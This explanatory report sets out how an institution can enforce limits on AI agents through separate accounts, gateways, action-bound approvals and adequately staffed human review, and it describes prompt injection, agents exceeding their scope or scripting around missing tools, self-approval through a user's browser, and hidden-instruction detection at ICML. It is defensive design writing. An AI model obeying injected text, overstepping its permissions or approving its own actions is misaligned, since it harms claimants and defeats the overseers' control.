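Suppose the benefits office wants its system to write letters that only a caseworker can send. The simplest set-up is an account that can write and send letters, plus an instruction never to send one. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that such an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but provides no mechanism to prevent it. If the system sends one letter in 20,000 despite the instruction (an invented rate) and the office writes 1,000 letters a day, about one unapproved letter goes out each month.

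Some letters may be much riskier because the system reads documents from outside the office. If a claimant uploads a file containing the words "send the approval letter now", the system may treat them as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. AI laboratories also reported in 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in other software) had exceeded their authorised scope, which is another reason not to rely on instructions to limit a system.

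An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "save draft" or "send letter" that a developer makes available to it. In the second set-up, the developer deletes the "send letter" tool but leaves the system running under the same account. Misreading an instruction is then no longer enough to make the system send a letter.

But the account can still send messages, so the limit holds only if the system has no other way to use the account. An agent that can write and run code might write its own function for sending messages. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as an emerging concern, since most agents in companies don't have unrestricted code execution. A developer might also restore the sending tool in an update without knowing why a colleague removed it.

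In the third set-up, the system has its own account, which can read claims and save drafts but cannot send letters. A separate service sends the letters, and only after a staff member logs in and releases them. If the system tries to send a letter by any method, the letter software blocks it.

| What goes wrong | Instruction only | Send button removed | Separate account and staff login |
|---|---|---|---|
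| The system misreads its instruction | The letter can go out | The letter stays in the queue | The letter stays in the queue |
| A claimant's document tells the system to send | The letter can go out | The letter stays, unless the system has another way to use the account | The letter stays in the queue |
| The system writes its own code for sending | The letter can go out | The letter can go out | The software refuses |
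| An update restores the send button | The letter can go out | The letter can go out | The software refuses |
| A caseworker releases a letter unread | The letter goes out | The letter goes out | The letter goes out |

Only the third set-up passes the test, and only while its parts stay separate. If the system works inside the caseworker's browser while she is logged in to the sending service, it may be able to release letters under her login. An administrator could also give the system's account sending rights while fixing an unrelated fault. The second set-up is still worth using where the third isn't available, because misread instructions are probably more common than agents that write their own workaround for a missing tool.

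### Drafting email without permission to send it

Whether an office can build the third set-up depends partly on its software suppliers. An office that emails claimants needs a permission that lets a program create drafts but not send them, and Google and Microsoft differ on whether they offer one.

A program that connects to a Gmail mailbox needs one or more named permissions, which Google calls scopes. Google describes the relevant one, gmail.compose, as "Manage drafts and send emails", and its list has no permission for drafts alone. Google's *Method* pages for creating a draft and for sending one list the same three permissions, any of which is enough, so a program allowed to create drafts can also send them. Google does offer a permission for sending alone, gmail.send, which lets a program send email but not create drafts.

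Google's Gmail connector for AI agents is an example of the second set-up. It lets an agent such as Claude work with a Gmail account through nine tools, including one for creating drafts but none for sending them. But Google's guide tells developers to request the gmail.compose permission, which also allows sending, so the token (the digital key that the agent's software presents to Gmail) can be used to send email. Google also warns in the guide that emails may contain hidden instructions that hijack the session.

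How much this matters depends on where the token is stored. The application that runs the agent normally keeps the token, and the AI model can't use it directly. If the application stores the token in a file that the agent's code can read, leaving out the send tool offers little protection. In a later version of the guide, Google requires most developers to register the connecting software as an "AI-powered agent". It is unclear whether registration also prevents software from using the token to send mail outside the connector.

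Microsoft separates permission to draft email from permission to send it. It lists Mail.ReadWrite as the permission a program needs to create a draft, and only Mail.Send for sending an existing one. A benefits office would probably use shared mailboxes, and the equivalent drafting permission for those "does not include permission to send mail", according to the third-party reference page *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*. An office can therefore stop its system from sending email by granting the drafting permission and withholding Mail.Send.

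However, Mail.ReadWrite allows much more than drafting. A program with this permission can also read the mailbox and, for now, change the subject, text and recipients of emails that have already arrived. If a claimant writes that she has savings of £1,700, a faulty drafting system could change that figure in her email, and a caseworker who checked the draft against the email would find that they agreed. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026 such changes will require a further permission, which an administrator must approve. Programs with Mail.ReadWrite will still be able to edit drafts.

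Microsoft's permissions can enforce "draft but don't send", but Google's can't on their own. An office that uses Gmail would have to keep the Gmail access token away from the AI system. The system could save its text in the office's own database, and a short conventional program could copy each text into the drafts folder. That program would hold a token that can send, but its code is fixed, and an engineer can read all of it to confirm that it only creates drafts.

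### Giving the system only what the task needs

Mail.ReadWrite falls short of least privilege, the security principle of giving each program only the permissions its task requires. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) applies this principle to AI agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. He assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent. A missing permission would still limit the agent, because it can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, but an instruction wouldn't. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how many attacks his design would stop.

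An institution can set permissions for each task instead of each product. If a benefits office uses one AI model both to flag claims and to write letters, it should run the two jobs under different accounts. The flagging account needs permission to read claims and add a mark, but not to see the letter queue.

Another approach, proposed by Mouzouni (2026) in *Context Kubernetes*, is to make an agent's permissions a strict subset of its user's, so that there is always at least one thing the user can do and the agent can't. For anything both can do, the agent must need at least as much approval as the user. His prototype refuses to register an agent that breaks this rule. But if a caseworker can do 40 things and her agent can do 39 of them, including sending letters, the agent still meets the subset requirement. The office therefore still has to work out which permissions the task needs.

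The upper bound does help with a different problem. Suppose the system's account can read every claim, while a trainee may read only her own team's. She can ask the system about her neighbour's claim, which another team handles, and get details she could not open herself. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Podala Narasimha proposes that the system present the user's authority along with its own, so that the database allows only what both may do.

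Ordinary permissions are also often too coarse to express the rule an office wants. In Kubernetes, a permission that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running also lets it set the number to zero, which shuts the program down. Preventing that takes a second check that reads the content of each request. Likewise, a permission to edit awards lets a system cut a £92 award to nothing as well as raise it to £120. The office could add a check in the claims database that rejects any cut made from the system's account. Because the check is in the database, it would still work if somebody copied the system's credential and used it from another program.

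### A checkpoint that every action must pass

These checks work only if the system can't bypass them. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network connection to the software it manages. It can reach only a gateway, which identifies the agent, checks the specific action it requests, and logs the request before passing it on. He calls this "complete mediation", an old computer security principle that requires a check on every action.

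For the benefits office, the sending service is the checkpoint for letters, but claimants may also receive text messages and notices in an online account. If the system can post notices to that account, it can tell a claimant that her claim has failed without sending a letter. The office therefore has to list every route the system could use to reach a claimant, and close each one or put a check on it. Old routes are the most likely to be missed, such as the mailing program that sends whatever is in the "outgoing" folder.

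The office also has to decide what happens when the checkpoint breaks down. If letters then go out unchecked, a crash removes the limit. One of Podala Narasimha's sample rules rejects a request when the software can't evaluate it, which engineers call failing closed. Failing closed here means that no letters go out until somebody repairs the checkpoint. That delay is tolerable for refusals but not for a letter a claimant needs today to avoid eviction, so caseworkers need a way to send urgent letters themselves, under their own logins.

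### Keeping the approval out of the system's reach

An approval gate provides no protection if the system that proposes an action can also approve it. This can happen by accident. Suppose a caseworker approves letters by clicking a button on a web page, and the office lets its AI agent operate her browser to save her time. The agent can then click the button itself, and the log will show that she approved the letter because the click came from her account.

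Mouzouni sets three conditions for approving serious actions, such as signing a contract. The approval must take place outside the environment in which the agent runs, the agent must be unable to read or write to the channel that carries the approval, and the person must prove her identity separately, for example with her phone or a fingerprint. The user can confirm lesser actions, such as sending an internal message, in the agent's own window. The agent is not allowed to request some actions, such as dismissing an employee. The benefits office might similarly let a caseworker confirm appointment letters in the drafting window but require a separate login for refusals.

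Mouzouni tested his prototype against five simulated attacks. A set-up that did not distinguish between permissions blocked none, permissions based on job roles blocked four, and his model blocked all five. He had designed the model specifically to catch the fifth attack, and the data were synthetic, so the test shows that the design works as intended but not how it would perform in a real organisation. Buyers may find his comparison with existing products more useful. He examined the published security designs of four major platforms for business agents and found that none built in this separation.

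### Approvals for one exact action

When a caseworker clicks "approve", the software has to record exactly what she approved. If it records only "the letter for claim 4471", the system can change the letter afterwards and her approval will still apply. If it records that she allowed the system to send letters, her approval also covers letters that haven't been written yet.

The sending service can tie each approval to one exact letter:

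1. When the system submits a draft, the service stores a copy that the system can't change and calculates a fingerprint, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one character.
2. The caseworker logs in, and the service shows her the stored copy.
3. If she approves it, the service records the fingerprint, the claimant's address, her name, the time and an expiry time.
4. Before sending, the service calculates the fingerprint again. It sends the letter only if the fingerprint and address match and the approval hasn't expired.
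5. It then marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it to send the letter twice.

The fingerprint covers only what the service includes in it. If the caseworker approves a template that says "your weekly award is [amount]" and another program fills in the figure later, she hasn't approved the figure. An attachment or a linked web page can also change after she has read it. The service should take the fingerprint from the letter with every figure filled in and every attachment included.

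The expiry time matters because a correct letter can become wrong. Suppose the caseworker approves an award of £92 on Monday, a new payslip arrives on Tuesday, and a backlog holds the letter until Thursday. With an expiry time of 24 hours, the letter would return to her. But if the payslip arrived an hour after she approved the letter, the letter could still go out before the approval expired. The service could also cancel an approval whenever somebody adds a document to the claim, though she would have to approve some letters again because of documents that don't affect the award.

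Approving each letter separately takes time, and people who get too many prompts tend to approve without reading. An office may therefore want to approve routine letters in groups. It can keep the approval exact by showing the caseworker a fixed list of, for example, 30 appointment letters and taking a fingerprint of the whole list. The system then can't add a 31st letter, as it could under a standing permission to send appointment letters.

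### Forbidden sequences of permitted actions

An office can check each action separately and still let the system break a rule. Suppose the system is allowed to read claimants' medical reports, because some awards depend on them, and to draft letters to landlords to confirm the rent. It needs both permissions, but if it reads a report and then writes to the landlord, it might mention the claimant's illness. Both actions would pass separate checks, the first as an authorised reading of a file and the second as an ordinary letter to a landlord.

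Small payments can add up to more than the limit on a single payment. If the system may make emergency payments of up to £50 without approval, it can pay one claimant £135 in three payments of £45.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that the thing to control is the whole path, meaning the series of steps an agent has taken on a task. They propose a function that an organisation would evaluate before each step:

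probability of a violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

For the landlord rule, the function could return 1 if the system has read a medical report during the task and now proposes to write to a landlord, and 0 otherwise. If it returns 1, the checkpoint would block the letter or hold it for approval. For emergency payments, the function would add up what the claimant has already received. The "state of the organisation" covers facts outside the task, such as what another agent has been doing.

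In this framework, ordinary permissions are a special case in which the function ignores the steps so far. Instructions fall outside the framework because they change which paths the agent is likely to take without checking the path it does take. The enforcement test therefore has to cover sequences as well as single actions. An account passes only if no sequence of permitted actions, including repeated ones, lets the system break the rule.

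Nobody can list every sequence of actions, because 20 permitted actions make 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, and agents have taken thousands of steps on a task. An office would have to write rules about kinds of information and kinds of recipient, which cover many sequences. These rules will block some harmless actions. For example, the landlord rule holds every letter to a landlord after the system has read a medical report, including letters that mention only the rent.

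The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Two of its three authors work at a company, Kyvvu. The paper assumes that organisations can write useful functions of this kind, and it acknowledges that calibrating the risks is an open problem. A rule that returns 0 or 1 is fairly easy to write, but an office has little basis for saying that a certain letter has a 3% chance of breaking the law. The central argument doesn't depend on such estimates, since the landlord example shows that separate checks can miss a violation.

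A human approver can miss it as well. If the caseworker reads in a polite letter that the tenant has been "unwell since March", she may not realise that the phrase came from a confidential report. Kaptein and colleagues note more generally that approving an action doesn't establish whether the steps leading up to it were acceptable. The sending service could help by listing, next to each draft, the documents the system read before writing it.

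Sometimes an office can prevent the sequence without tracking it. Podala Narasimha, crediting Willison and Meta, writes that serious harm usually requires one agent session to combine untrusted material, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of the three greatly limits the damage. The benefits office could have one program that reads medical reports but cannot write letters, and another that writes letters but cannot see the reports. The first would pass on only a fixed entry, such as "qualifies for the higher rate: yes". If it could pass on free text, the diagnosis could get into the letter, and the two programs would jointly break the rule even though neither had broken it alone.

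### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Researchers have proposed many ways to control agents' permissions, but an office that buys a commercial agent may get few of them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

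The proposals had three main aims. Twelve were meant to reduce the work of setting permissions, for instance by letting users write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the task. Eleven stated the rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, either through conventional software or by asking the user, so that no AI model had to judge whether an action was allowed. None fully achieved all three aims, and none included a mathematical proof that its enforcement software works correctly, although that software is a small part of an agent and so a sensible place to attempt a proof.

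The commercial agents mostly either asked the user to approve actions one by one or let an AI model approve them with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions, and the agent freely did things that needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. Codex could use an AI reviewer, but it was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time.

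They found that Claude created an email draft without asking even when the tool was set to "Needs approval" (the other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked"). The browser's technical record marked the request as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by removing the agent's access to the tool. A draft does little harm by itself, so the reviewing model may have judged the risk sensibly. But a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked and can't predict which other actions the model will let through, so by the enforcement test the setting was only a stated limit.

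An AI reviewer also provides less separation than a human approver with her own login, because a hidden instruction in a claimant's document may mislead both the agent and the reviewer if both read it. Michael and Roesner don't count enforcement code written by an AI model as deterministic either, partly because it is open to the same attack.

The products did better than the proposals at letting users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this, and two others treated a single yes or no as a rule for the future, with no way to undo it. But folder access in Claude Cowork, one of the products, wasn't limited to a single action or a set period. Once users had granted it, they couldn't withdraw it within the app, and an old session kept its access if they returned to it.

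Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, because the companies don't publish the code. The products also change quickly, so a particular fault may already be gone. Their comparison is better evidence for the general finding that the products they tried mostly lacked deterministic controls that researchers have built.

An institution also needs some limits that its staff can't lift, which the survey covers only in passing. Most of the proposals let individual users set their own permissions, but a caseworker in a benefits office shouldn't be able to remove every limit when she is in a hurry. Michael and Roesner note that an agent serving many people mustn't let any one of them determine its permissions, and they found only one proposal that considered malicious users.

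For now, an office that buys a commercial agent should put its most important limits in software the office controls, such as the agent's account, the claims database and the sending service. The office can test these limits without seeing the agent's code. An engineer can log in to a test copy with the agent's credential and try to send a letter, cut an award and post a notice to a claimant. If any attempt succeeds, that limit has failed. The office should repeat the test after every update to the agent or the software around it, because either kind of change could give the agent a new way around the limits.

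## Review that can refuse: staffing, authority, approvals and records

Technical limits can hold an AI-drafted letter until a caseworker releases it, but they can't make her read it. To be able to stop a bad letter, she needs her employer to ensure that she has time, information, the competence to judge the case, the power to change the outcome, and protection when she uses that power. Without these, her approval means little because she couldn't realistically have refused.

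### What the employer has to supply

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm. The EDPS treats time separately, as something the organisation must provide.

Managers can undermine the condition about intentions through the performance targets they set. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. Replacing them with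 more conscientious staff would have done little good under the same targets.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Under the checklist, a reviewer's task description should state that she may override the system, and the override button should be easy to reach. She should also be able to halt the whole system, without risking reprisals, if she suspects a systemic problem.

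The power to halt the system matters because an override corrects only one case. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office notices that the system has used last year's rent table in 12 claims. She can correct those 12, but her colleagues may be approving the same mistake in others. Unless she can stop the queue herself, she has to persuade a manager to stop it while incorrect awards go out.

For competence, the checklist recommends training on known failures and periodic tests in which reviewers decide cases without the system. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (As described earlier, those duties don't apply yet.)

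The checklist suggests hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need, which protects claimants' privacy. But an office that hides medical information from a caseworker may also hide a note about a disabled child that the system overlooked. The office should decide what to hide by looking at what reviewers have needed to correct past errors, as well as what the system used.

Protection from reprisals is easy to promise but harder to verify than the other conditions. A policy that says "staff may override freely" states a limit on managers but does not enforce it. The office could check whether caseworkers with more overrides get worse appraisals, after accounting for how often those overrides turn out to be right.

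The EDPS also warns against relying on reviewers to make a bad system usable. If a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, the institution shouldn't put it into production until it has fixed the problem.

### Three minutes a case

Suppose a system sends 600 cases a day to five reviewers, who each have six working hours. That leaves three minutes a case, which may be enough to confirm that a payslip matches a form, but not to read a long medical file.

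The average also doesn't show how much longer it takes to reject a recommendation than to approve it. A caseworker can approve with one click, but to reject she has to find the right figure and usually explain her decision. DLA Piper observes that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it.

Suppose an approval takes two minutes and a rejection takes 15. The greatest number of rejections the reviewers have time for is

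R = (T − N × a) / (r − a)

where T is the total time, N is the number of cases, a is the time for an approval and r is the time for a rejection. Approving all 600 cases would take 1,200 minutes. That leaves 600 minutes, and each rejection takes 13 minutes more than an approval, so the reviewers can reject at most 46 cases. If the system gets 60 wrong, they can't correct them all, even if they notice every one.

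If one reviewer is ill, the spare time falls from 600 minutes to 240, which is enough for only 18 rejections. Losing a fifth of the staff removes about three fifths of the office's capacity to refuse. Hiring a sixth reviewer would raise the limit to 73. A manager who checks only whether the queue is cleared won't see this difference, because reviewers can clear it at any of these staffing levels by approving more.

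All this assumes that a caseworker can find the errors in two minutes. If a careful check takes 12 minutes, the office needs 20 reviewers for 600 cases, and an office that bought the system to save labour probably won't hire them. With five reviewers it can check 150 cases properly, so it has to reduce the number of cases that need review, let some of them wait, or admit that it isn't properly reviewing most of them. Where the law permits, the office might let the system automatically settle the cases where an error would do the least harm, and tell claimants about this.

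The EDPS recommends limiting each reviewer's workload per shift and assigning no other duties during oversight work. With 12-minute checks, the limit would be 30 cases per reviewer. This protects claimants only if any further cases are held until someone reviews them. If the software releases every unreviewed case at the end of the day, the limit means that more cases go out unchecked.

For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS also suggests that two people review each case independently. This halves the number of cases the same staff can check. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer, since she might defer to a colleague much as she might to the system. The office also needs a rule for settling disagreements, or the more senior reviewer will tend to win.

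### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of impossibly fast review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had a system, called PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

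At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said the doctors didn't look at the claims one by one and that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

The Hospitalist reports Cigna's reply that it uses technology to verify the codes that doctors submit with a claim. One could reasonably argue that if a fixed list says the insurer doesn't cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's file may not change the answer. But then the people who wrote the list made the decision, and the doctor's name on the denial suggests an individual medical judgment that nobody made. Becker's Payer Issues notes that many states require medical directors to review patient files.

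Successful appeals are some evidence of wrong denials, but weaker evidence than they might seem. In a letter to Cigna, congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures on refusals to authorise treatment in advance. About 80% of those appealed were overturned. ProPublica quotes her as suggesting that, if those figures were any guide to Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx might be leaving policyholders to pay for care their insurance should cover. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower than 80%. But patients who don't appeal have to pay the bill even if the denial was wrong.

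Cigna customers sued the company in California in 2023. The plaintiffs' summary in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) alleges that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of insurance claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let the lawsuit proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, and allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

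No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties say Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They ask the judge to let the two remaining plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two sets of lawyers are sharing witness interviews.

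### Job applicants whom nobody considers

Review can also fail for only some of the people in a queue. Most employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores and choose by hand who advanced. The ICO's evidence indicated that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. They couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones.

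In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review every score. She concentrates on the green candidates and assesses them properly, but she looks at only some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

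This manager had the information, the training and apparently the power to advance a red candidate. She may have lacked time, which another training course wouldn't give her. If she has three hours for 300 applications and spends five minutes on each of 30 green ones, she has 30 minutes left for the other 270, or less than seven seconds each.

An employer that can't provide the time could instead apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. If it wants real human involvement, it could show the reviewer applications in random order and hide the system's colours at first. Reviewing 300 applications in three hours would still be too fast, but she would no longer spend nearly all her time on people the system already favoured.

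The recruitment findings are a reason to distrust employers' own accounts of their reviews. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. That research covered all kinds of AI use, so it doesn't directly contradict the recruitment findings. But the employers in those findings also believed that people were making their decisions.

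### Asking people to approve an agent's actions

Institutions that use agents have to decide how often to ask a person for approval. Asking about every action may wear people out, though it seems safest. An AI model could review routine actions instead, or users could set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these three arrangements.

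The experiment involved 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, where the assistant did something the user hadn't asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed each action beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. The third group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

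| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach let through | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 148 of 245 (60%) | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The AI reviewer correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so every one that got through in that group was approved by a person. In the group with rules, people also approved 133 of the 148 that got through, and the other 15 ran automatically.

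The rules failed mainly because they put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interrupting any assigned task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead, and 17 of those 23 agreed when the assistant asked to read their private messages.

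The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules. People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Assigned tasks mostly went ahead in all three groups, and participants reported similar levels of control, including those whose rules had protected them least.

People sometimes welcome overreach, so 40% isn't simply an error rate. All 31 people with rules who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and that seems to carry little risk of harm. More worryingly, people approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they were asked about under an "ask" rule, even though they had said before the task that the assistant should never take those actions.

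The participants had nothing real to lose, which may have made them careless. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, although the original participants alone gave similar results. The difference between rules and approval of each action was about 20 percentage points after adjustment (uncertainty range 8 to 32) and is fairly secure. The difference between rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

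The best lesson for an institution is to settle some questions before anyone is asked to approve a request. A software block, such as the earlier rule about medical reports and landlords, still works when the caseworker is tired, and it leaves her fewer requests to consider.

### How software practitioners answer requests

Experienced users get tired of approving things too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (they could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. They were describing their own behaviour, so they are probably less careful than they reported.

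One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". This is a fair objection to approving every action. If an agent saves an hour of work but needs an hour of supervision, the user gains nothing and will look for a way to turn the prompts off.

The practitioners surveyed used their limited attention sensibly. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. An organisation can help by making dangerous requests stand out and removing prompts for harmless ones. But practitioners can only be suspicious of requests that look dangerous, and 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed.

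Salerno and colleagues also recommend that systems distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach. In the benefits office, a caseworker who rejects a letter might mean that it has the wrong date, or that the system shouldn't be writing to this claimant at all. If the software offers only a "reject" button, the system may produce another version, which she has to reject again. The office also shouldn't conclude from 50 approvals in a row that she wants the system to stop asking, because she may just have stopped reading the letters.

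### What an auditor needs to reconstruct a review

A log entry reading "approved by J. Smith, 10:42" shows only that someone clicked a button. Phiri (2026), who started the discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* on a European Commission website, asks whether an organisation could show six months later what the reviewer saw, what confidence score the system displayed, which version produced the recommendation and whether the reviewer could still intervene. The contributors offer opinions rather than research, but their list is practical.

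For a claim in the benefits office, a useful record might look like this:

| What the office records | Invented example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the caseworker saw | A recommendation of £92 and two payslips; she did not open the bank statement | Whether she had looked at the relevant evidence |
| The system version | Version 4.2, with April's rent table | Whether other claims have the same error |
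| The time she spent | Six minutes with the claim open, two of them active | Whether she could have read what she opened |
| Whether she could still refuse | The payment was on hold until 5 p.m. | Whether her answer could affect the outcome |
| The change she made | From £92 to £120 | How her decision differed from the system's |
| Her reason | "The system counted the March payslip twice" | Whether the file supports her |

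The office has to save some of this at the moment of the decision. If the log contains only a link to the claim, an auditor who opens it six months later sees the current file, including documents that arrived after the caseworker decided. The office should keep a copy of what was on her screen or a list of the exact document versions she saw. It must also be able to connect her record to the approval of that specific letter or payment.

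Nobody reads a 40-page file in 20 seconds, so a very short review time can show that a proper review didn't happen. A long time doesn't show that one did, because the caseworker may have left the claim open while doing something else. If managers start using review times to judge productivity, staff will also learn to produce the times managers want.

If the office asks for reasons only when a caseworker overrides the system, she can save time by agreeing with it. The office could reduce this incentive by also asking for a short reason on a random share of approvals. It shouldn't let the AI system write these reasons for her, because then every record would look thorough, even when the caseworker never opened the file. In the discussion that Phiri began, one contributor expects AI agents to do much of the work of monitoring human oversight, and another replies that such agents can verify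 that a step took place but can't supply a judgment that nobody recorded.

Somebody then has to read the records. The EDPS suggests recording and analysing every override and auditing a fixed share of all decision logs, such as 10%. If the benefits office decides 600 claims a day, a 10% audit covers 60 logs. At ten minutes each, they would take ten hours, more than one reviewer's working day. An office without the staff for this could sample fewer logs, but it should include both approvals and refusals, because a sample of overrides alone leaves out the errors that reviewers accepted. Audits also happen after the decision, so they help later claimants more than the one whose award was wrong.

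### Punishing people who skip the review

Records let an institution penalize people who don't do the review they promised. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did this in 2026. It offered reviewers two policies on large language models (LLMs), one that banned their use and one that allowed them for tasks such as polishing a review. It assigned reviewers to the ban only if they had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

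*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for violations. They hid an instruction in each paper, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person then checked every flagged review.

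ICML's organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM had used one in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using an LLM in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were authors who had to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

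This process was fair to the reviewers. They had agreed to a clear rule and had an alternative if they wanted to use an LLM. The organisers could prove a violation without judging anyone's writing style, and they estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. Reviewers who had broken the rule most often received the harshest personal penalty. The process was less fair to their co-authors, who lost a paper because of a review they may have known nothing about.

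The method catches only the most careless violations, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer could remove the hidden instruction or rewrite the output, and the models didn't always follow the instruction. The organisers also didn't judge the quality of the reviews, so the check would catch someone who read a paper carefully but let an LLM write the review, and miss someone who skimmed it and wrote three lazy paragraphs by hand. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject the papers of people who submit low-quality reviews, but poor quality is much harder to prove than the presence of a hidden phrase.

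For its 2026 conference, ICLR instead let reviewers use LLMs but required them to disclose it and take responsibility for the result, with penalties for those who didn't. This is closer to what most institutions want from their staff, but an organiser needs other evidence to detect undisclosed use.

An employer controls its staff's workload, so it should be more cautious than a conference about punishing individuals. If one of five caseworkers approves 40-page files in ten seconds while the others take ten minutes, her manager has good reason to investigate her. If all five approve files that quickly, the problem is probably the size of the queue. The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of a failure before blaming the operator.

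The office should also penalise caseworkers for approving awards without reading the file, even when the award is correct, but not for honest mistakes made after reading it. If it penalises every wrong outcome, caseworkers will avoid hard cases or follow the system so that they can blame it. Penalising those who open none of the documents, which the log can show, gives caseworkers a reason to read them.

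### Stopping a supplier from adding new powers

A supplier can change what a system does without anyone in the office deciding that it should. An update might add automatic approval of low-risk claims, switched on by default, and the caseworkers would notice only that their queue was shorter. A less obvious update might change how the system calculates income, replacing the errors reviewers have learned to look for with new ones.

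The EDPS advises institutions to re-evaluate human oversight whenever they update a system, since a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. They can do this only if they know about the update. DLA Piper recommends that suppliers provide information about changes, logs and a way to override the system, and that contracts with regulated buyers support audits and incident handling. It also suggests asking who can pause the system and how quickly.

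The benefits office could go further and write these terms into its contract:

- The supplier may not switch on a new function, data source or connection to other software until a named person at the office agrees in writing.
- New functions arrive switched off.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model or a change in how the system makes recommendations, so that the office can test it and retrain staff.
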